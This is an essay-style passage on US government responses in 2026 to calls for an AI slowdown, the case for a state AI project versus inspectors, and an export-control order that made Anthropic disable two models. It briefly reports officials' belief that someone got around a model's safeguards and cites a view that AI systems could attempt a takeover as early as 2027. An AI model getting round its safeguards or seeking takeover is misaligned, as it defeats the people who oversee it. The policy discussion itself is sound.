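The Trump administration's statements in 2026 give some idea of how the people running a state project would see these questions. Within a day of Amodei's call to pace the frontier, Trump said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

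That last remark would be a poor basis for a pause. A president who relies on his own judgement still needs someone to show him the log, and he needs to believe it when it contradicts what he has said in public. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) attributed Trump's position to competition with China and thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident, partly because Congress was divided.

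The administration later changed its tools but largely kept its position. The White House Accord left the decision to stop with the companies, and Trump described it as "self-policing", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of making sure America "continues to lead the World". The force is also to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This is at least a form of the public input Barnett and Scher had in mind. In a 13 October memorandum on its own task force, the Justice Department wrote of promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation", as quoted in The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

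The Talking Points Memo opinion article *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* argues that the new official name shifts the question from whether to build superintelligence to how to win the race to it. The name's effect is hard to measure, but an official who recommended a halt would be opposing the goal his own programme is named after.

By late November, more people outside the administration wanted to slow down. Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump in 2025 that America must win the AI war and now runs AI development at Meta, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems and called on the industry to depart from its default path. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded by demanding that Congress pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.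 Her party will have majorities in the new Congress, but without Trump's signature a pause would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

None of this amounts to a change in the government's position as of early December 2026. Trump was speaking about slowing private companies, and he might respond differently to a safety warning in a project he controlled. It is safer to assume that the leaders of a project founded under this administration would regard a pause as a loss, and that the next president would inherit both its mission and its data centres.

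### Stopping a company without owning it

The same administration has shown that a government can stop a private company's models within hours. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The government held no shares in Anthropic and did not need a new law or a board vote.

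The order stopped people from using the models but did not stop Anthropic from training others. It also covered the company's own foreign employees, so a similar order about a model still in training could take many researchers off the work without mentioning training. A direct order to halt a training run would probably need a clearer legal basis.

It is unclear whether the government stopped the right thing. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the flaws it had been shown were minor and already known, that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without a workaround, and that the order resulted from a misunderstanding. This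 is one side's account, and the company had a commercial interest in it. If this account is accurate, officials stopped a model over a minor flaw and might also miss a serious one.

Supporters of a state project can fairly argue for government ownership on the grounds that warnings would reach decision-makers sooner. An engineer who spotted a problem in the log would work for the government, and the report could reach someone with the authority to act that same morning. A regulator who sees a private model only shortly before its release may learn of the danger too late.

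A government can get that knowledge without owning the AI companies. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a RAND paper that recommends the United States invest now in tracking what frontier systems can do at home and abroad, in regulators who understand them, and in emergency plans. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would prefer inspection to nationalization, but the advice doesn't depend on who owns the companies. Congress could place inspectors inside the companies with a legal right to the training logs and a duty to report an alarm within the hour.

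Those inspectors would need time to learn the work. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that shutting down a dangerous system is harder than it sounds. He was head of safety at the government's AI testing centre until this year and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, rules and risk management needed to slow down later. He also thinks AI systems could attempt a takeover as early as 2027. A new state project would spend much of the time before then moving staff, clearing them and securing its buildings, while inspectors could start at the companies' existing sites.
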